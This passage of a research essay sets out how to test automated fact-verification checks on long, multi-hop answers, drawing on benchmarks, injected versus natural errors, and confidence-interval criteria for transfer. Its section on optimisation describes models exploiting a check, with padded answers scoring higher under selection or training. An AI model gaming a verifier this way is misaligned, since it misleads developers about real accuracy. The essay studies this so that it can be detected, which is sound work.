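The question "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" reveals what to look up first. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) presents WebDetective, a set of 200 questions without such hints. One is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", an Australian footballer. With hints, it would be "Who is the husband of the stepmother of Kane Cornes's brother?" The researchers hide names in a copy of Wikipedia so that each person in the chain is named only on the previous person's page, and the program has to find the path through the brother and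 the stepmother itself.

A question was kept only if a language model couldn't answer it from memory, could answer it with the full chain, and failed when any one link was missing. People then reviewed the questions. The example still shows how hard it is to write a chain with no gaps. Brothers can have different fathers, so a strict verifier could reasonably refuse to call the answer supported.

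The scoring measures searching and reasoning separately. GPT-5 had enough information, from its search or its memory, for 79.0% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. The best of the 25 models from 2025, o3-Pro, answered 56.0% correctly. A test of checks could do the same by recording whether the search found enough evidence before scoring the verdict.

#### Questions that the documents can't answer

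A test of a check also needs answers for which "no evidence found" is the right verdict. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, present a program that takes any document collection and generates questions the collection can't answer. The program finds recent outside articles on the same topics, combines two to six passages, including at least one from those articles, and has a language model write a question that needs all of them. It then confirms that the ten most relevant passages in the collection aren't enough to answer the question. The program produced 3,048 questions for two collections.

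To test for shortcuts, the researchers gave models the outside articles as well and applied the 2020 probe. Disconnected reasoning accounted for at most 23.6% of performance on the new questions, compared with up to 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier set. But even with every document, the models scored at most 31.9 out of 100 on the new questions, compared with 84.4 on the earlier set. Some of the new questions may be faulty, because the language model Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and verified them, and the researchers reviewed only a subset by hand. Anyone using these questions to test a check should first confirm that people can answer them with the full evidence.

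#### Scores for each hop

Removing evidence shows whether a hop matters, but researchers also need to know which hop goes wrong. *Omanic* contains 967 human-reviewed four-hop questions, each with at least one calculation and a reference answer for every hop. When given the correct answers to the earlier hops, GPT-5.4 got each of the first three hops right 85% to 87% of the time, but the fourth only 66% of the time. When it wrote out its reasoning, its accuracy on the fourth hop rose to 80%, still the lowest of the four.

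When models had to use their own earlier answers, their average error rate on the fourth and last hop was 33.0%, 4.7 points higher than when they were given the correct earlier answers. So mistakes carried over from earlier hops explain only a small part of the difficulty. In the published example, the last hop is to name the Irish party that began 35 years before 1968, which requires both a subtraction and an obscure fact. The fourth hops may be hard because of their content rather than their position.

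A researcher could test a verifier the same way, by having it judge each step twice, once with earlier steps that people have confirmed and once with earlier steps that the verifier itself accepted.

### Injected errors and natural ones

The matched experiment depends on injected errors because it is impractical to wait for a model to make the same mistake in four kinds of answer. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which also injects errors, adds that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different between models, and expensive to label. With an injected error, the researcher knows exactly which words are false.

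But a check that catches injected errors may miss natural ones. Belikova and Rykov warn that a set of injected errors reflects the procedure used to create it. For example, *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) reports a best word-level F1 score of 52% for finding false words in a test built mostly from controlled replacements. On 147 errors from published corrections, GPT-5.4, the best model in the study, scored 16.9%. People made those errors, and many depended on background knowledge, so the gap could be smaller for errors made by AI systems.

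*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for detectors trained on errors that a language model had inserted into scientific peer reviews. The researchers searched 1,161 real reviews by hand and found 20 genuine errors, and the best detector caught all 20. However, its false alarm rate was 22.1%, which would mean about 250 false alarms if the rate refers to whole reviews. Catching 20 out of 20 is also compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 83%.

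Researchers can make injected errors more realistic by copying the kinds that models make. *InFi-Check* (2026) injects six kinds, from a classification that covered about 99% of the errors in 2,250 summaries written by models. The proportions of each kind also affect the measured sensitivity. Suppose a check catches 90% of changed dates and 50% of false causes. On a test with equal numbers of each, its sensitivity is 70%. If 80% of natural errors are false causes and the rest are changed dates, its sensitivity in use is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. Researchers should report sensitivity for each kind of error and weight the results by how often each occurs in real answers.

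Injected errors may not be an adequate substitute for natural ones, even when they match closely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers injected arithmetic errors that reproduced nearly all of the mistakes a model made on its own. Training on them still failed to teach models to correct themselves. The experiment was about training, not testing a check, but it is a reason to keep some natural errors in any test.

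Belikova and Rykov also describe an intermediate method, in which researchers make a model more likely to err, for instance by withholding a document needed for the answer, and collect the resulting errors. The model produces these errors itself, but the set contains too many of the kind that the intervention provokes.

Injected errors are best for comparing the four cells, because only they can be identical in each, while natural errors are best for estimating how well the check would work in practice. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for mistakes in mathematical models of planning problems, used both. The researchers made a clean set and an injected set from 484 verified problems. They also had 13 language models attempt the same problems, which gave 6,292 outputs as a source of natural errors. A test of evidence checks could use questions in the same way, but somebody would have to audit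 the labels, because specialists missed many planted errors in *DeepFact*.

### Testing a check under optimisation

A check may work on ordinary answers but fail once a developer uses it to choose or train a model. For example, training on a VeriScore reward produced well-supported answers that a language-model judge predicted people would find less useful. Developers who plan to use a check for choosing or training models therefore need to test it in that role.

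The easiest test involves no training. A model writes 16 answers to each question, the check scores them, and independent judges compare the highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen one. The judges could be people, or a program that uses a different model and a different search engine. They shouldn't be told which answer the check scored highest.

Some of the apparent gain will be luck. Suppose the true accuracy of the 16 answers varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the check's score adds random error of its own. If both follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 scores lies on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected gains are:

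| Standard deviation of the check's error | Gain in the check's score | Real gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.5 points | 6.2 points |
| 10 points | 19.7 points | 3.9 points |

Selecting answers with the noisier check produces a larger measured improvement but a smaller real one. This is a mild case because the error is random. If the check also gives padded answers higher scores, selection will favour padding and could make the answers worse.

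The researcher should run this with the same number of candidates in all four cells, then repeat it with 4 and 64 candidates. If the independent score levels off or falls while the check's score keeps rising, the check is no longer a reliable guide. A harder test is to train a model on the check's score and have the judges assess answers from several points in training. A check can pass the selection test and still fail this one, because training can expose weaknesses in the check that don't show up in any set of 16 ordinary answers.

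### What would count for and against transfer

Parts of this programme already exist, mostly in benchmarks that researchers built for other purposes:

| Failure | Test | Existing benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut-off doesn't suit longer answers | Freeze it and compare the four cells | None with all four cells matched | The matched set itself |
| Splitting changes the answer's meaning | Supply correct claims | The hand-labelled claims in *MedScore* | Three answers, with no short versions |
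| The search misses a document | Supply correct documents | WebDetective | Tests systems that answer, not checks |
| The verifier doesn't combine documents | Remove one needed document | The rebuilt questions of Tao and colleagues | Invented facts, so no web search |
| The check treats missing evidence as an error, or as support | Use questions the documents can't answer | The questions of Liu, Li and colleagues | Little human review |
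| A wrong step leads to a right answer | Judge each step with the earlier ones supplied | *GRACE*, *Omanic* | No long answers |
| True claims mislead in combination | Change only how they are combined | *MontageLie* | Mostly the order of events in stories |
| The labels are wrong | Plant claims with known answers | *DeepFact* | 15 reports in the main test |
| A model exploits the check | Select or train against it | The padded biographies in *CORE* | No independent human scores |

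The researcher should set the criteria before running anything, because four cells and several measures make it easy to find a favourable comparison afterwards. A reasonable choice is to let sensitivity fall by up to 10 points and the false alarm rate rise by up to 5 points. The second limit is tighter because false alarms add up over a long answer.

The check transfers to a cell if the 95% confidence intervals rule out changes larger than these. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a small test usually won't find one. With 250 wrong answers per cell and a true sensitivity of 85% in both cells, the interval extends about 6 points either way, which is narrow enough. Measuring the false alarm rate precisely enough takes about 560 correct answers per cell if the rate is 10% in both. The total is about 3,240 target claims, and one run would cost roughly $3,800 at DeepFact-Eval's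 price of $1.16 per claim. Matching would lower the total.

A change counts against transfer if it exceeds the limit and its interval excludes zero. Results in between are inconclusive and require more items. If the loss disappears with a new cut-off, the check only needs recalibrating. If a check developed on long multi-hop answers does no better in the same cell, the loss is due to the difficulty of the answers, not to the original check being built for short ones, though users still shouldn't rely on the original check there.

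The researcher should apply the limits to each cell separately. A check could pass on long single-hop answers but fail on short multi-hop ones, which would mean that it can handle length but can't combine facts. Before anyone relies on the check in practice, it should also stay within the limits when tested on natural errors. For use in training, the share of the check's reported gain that also appears in the independent judges' scores should be at least as large on long answers as on short ones.
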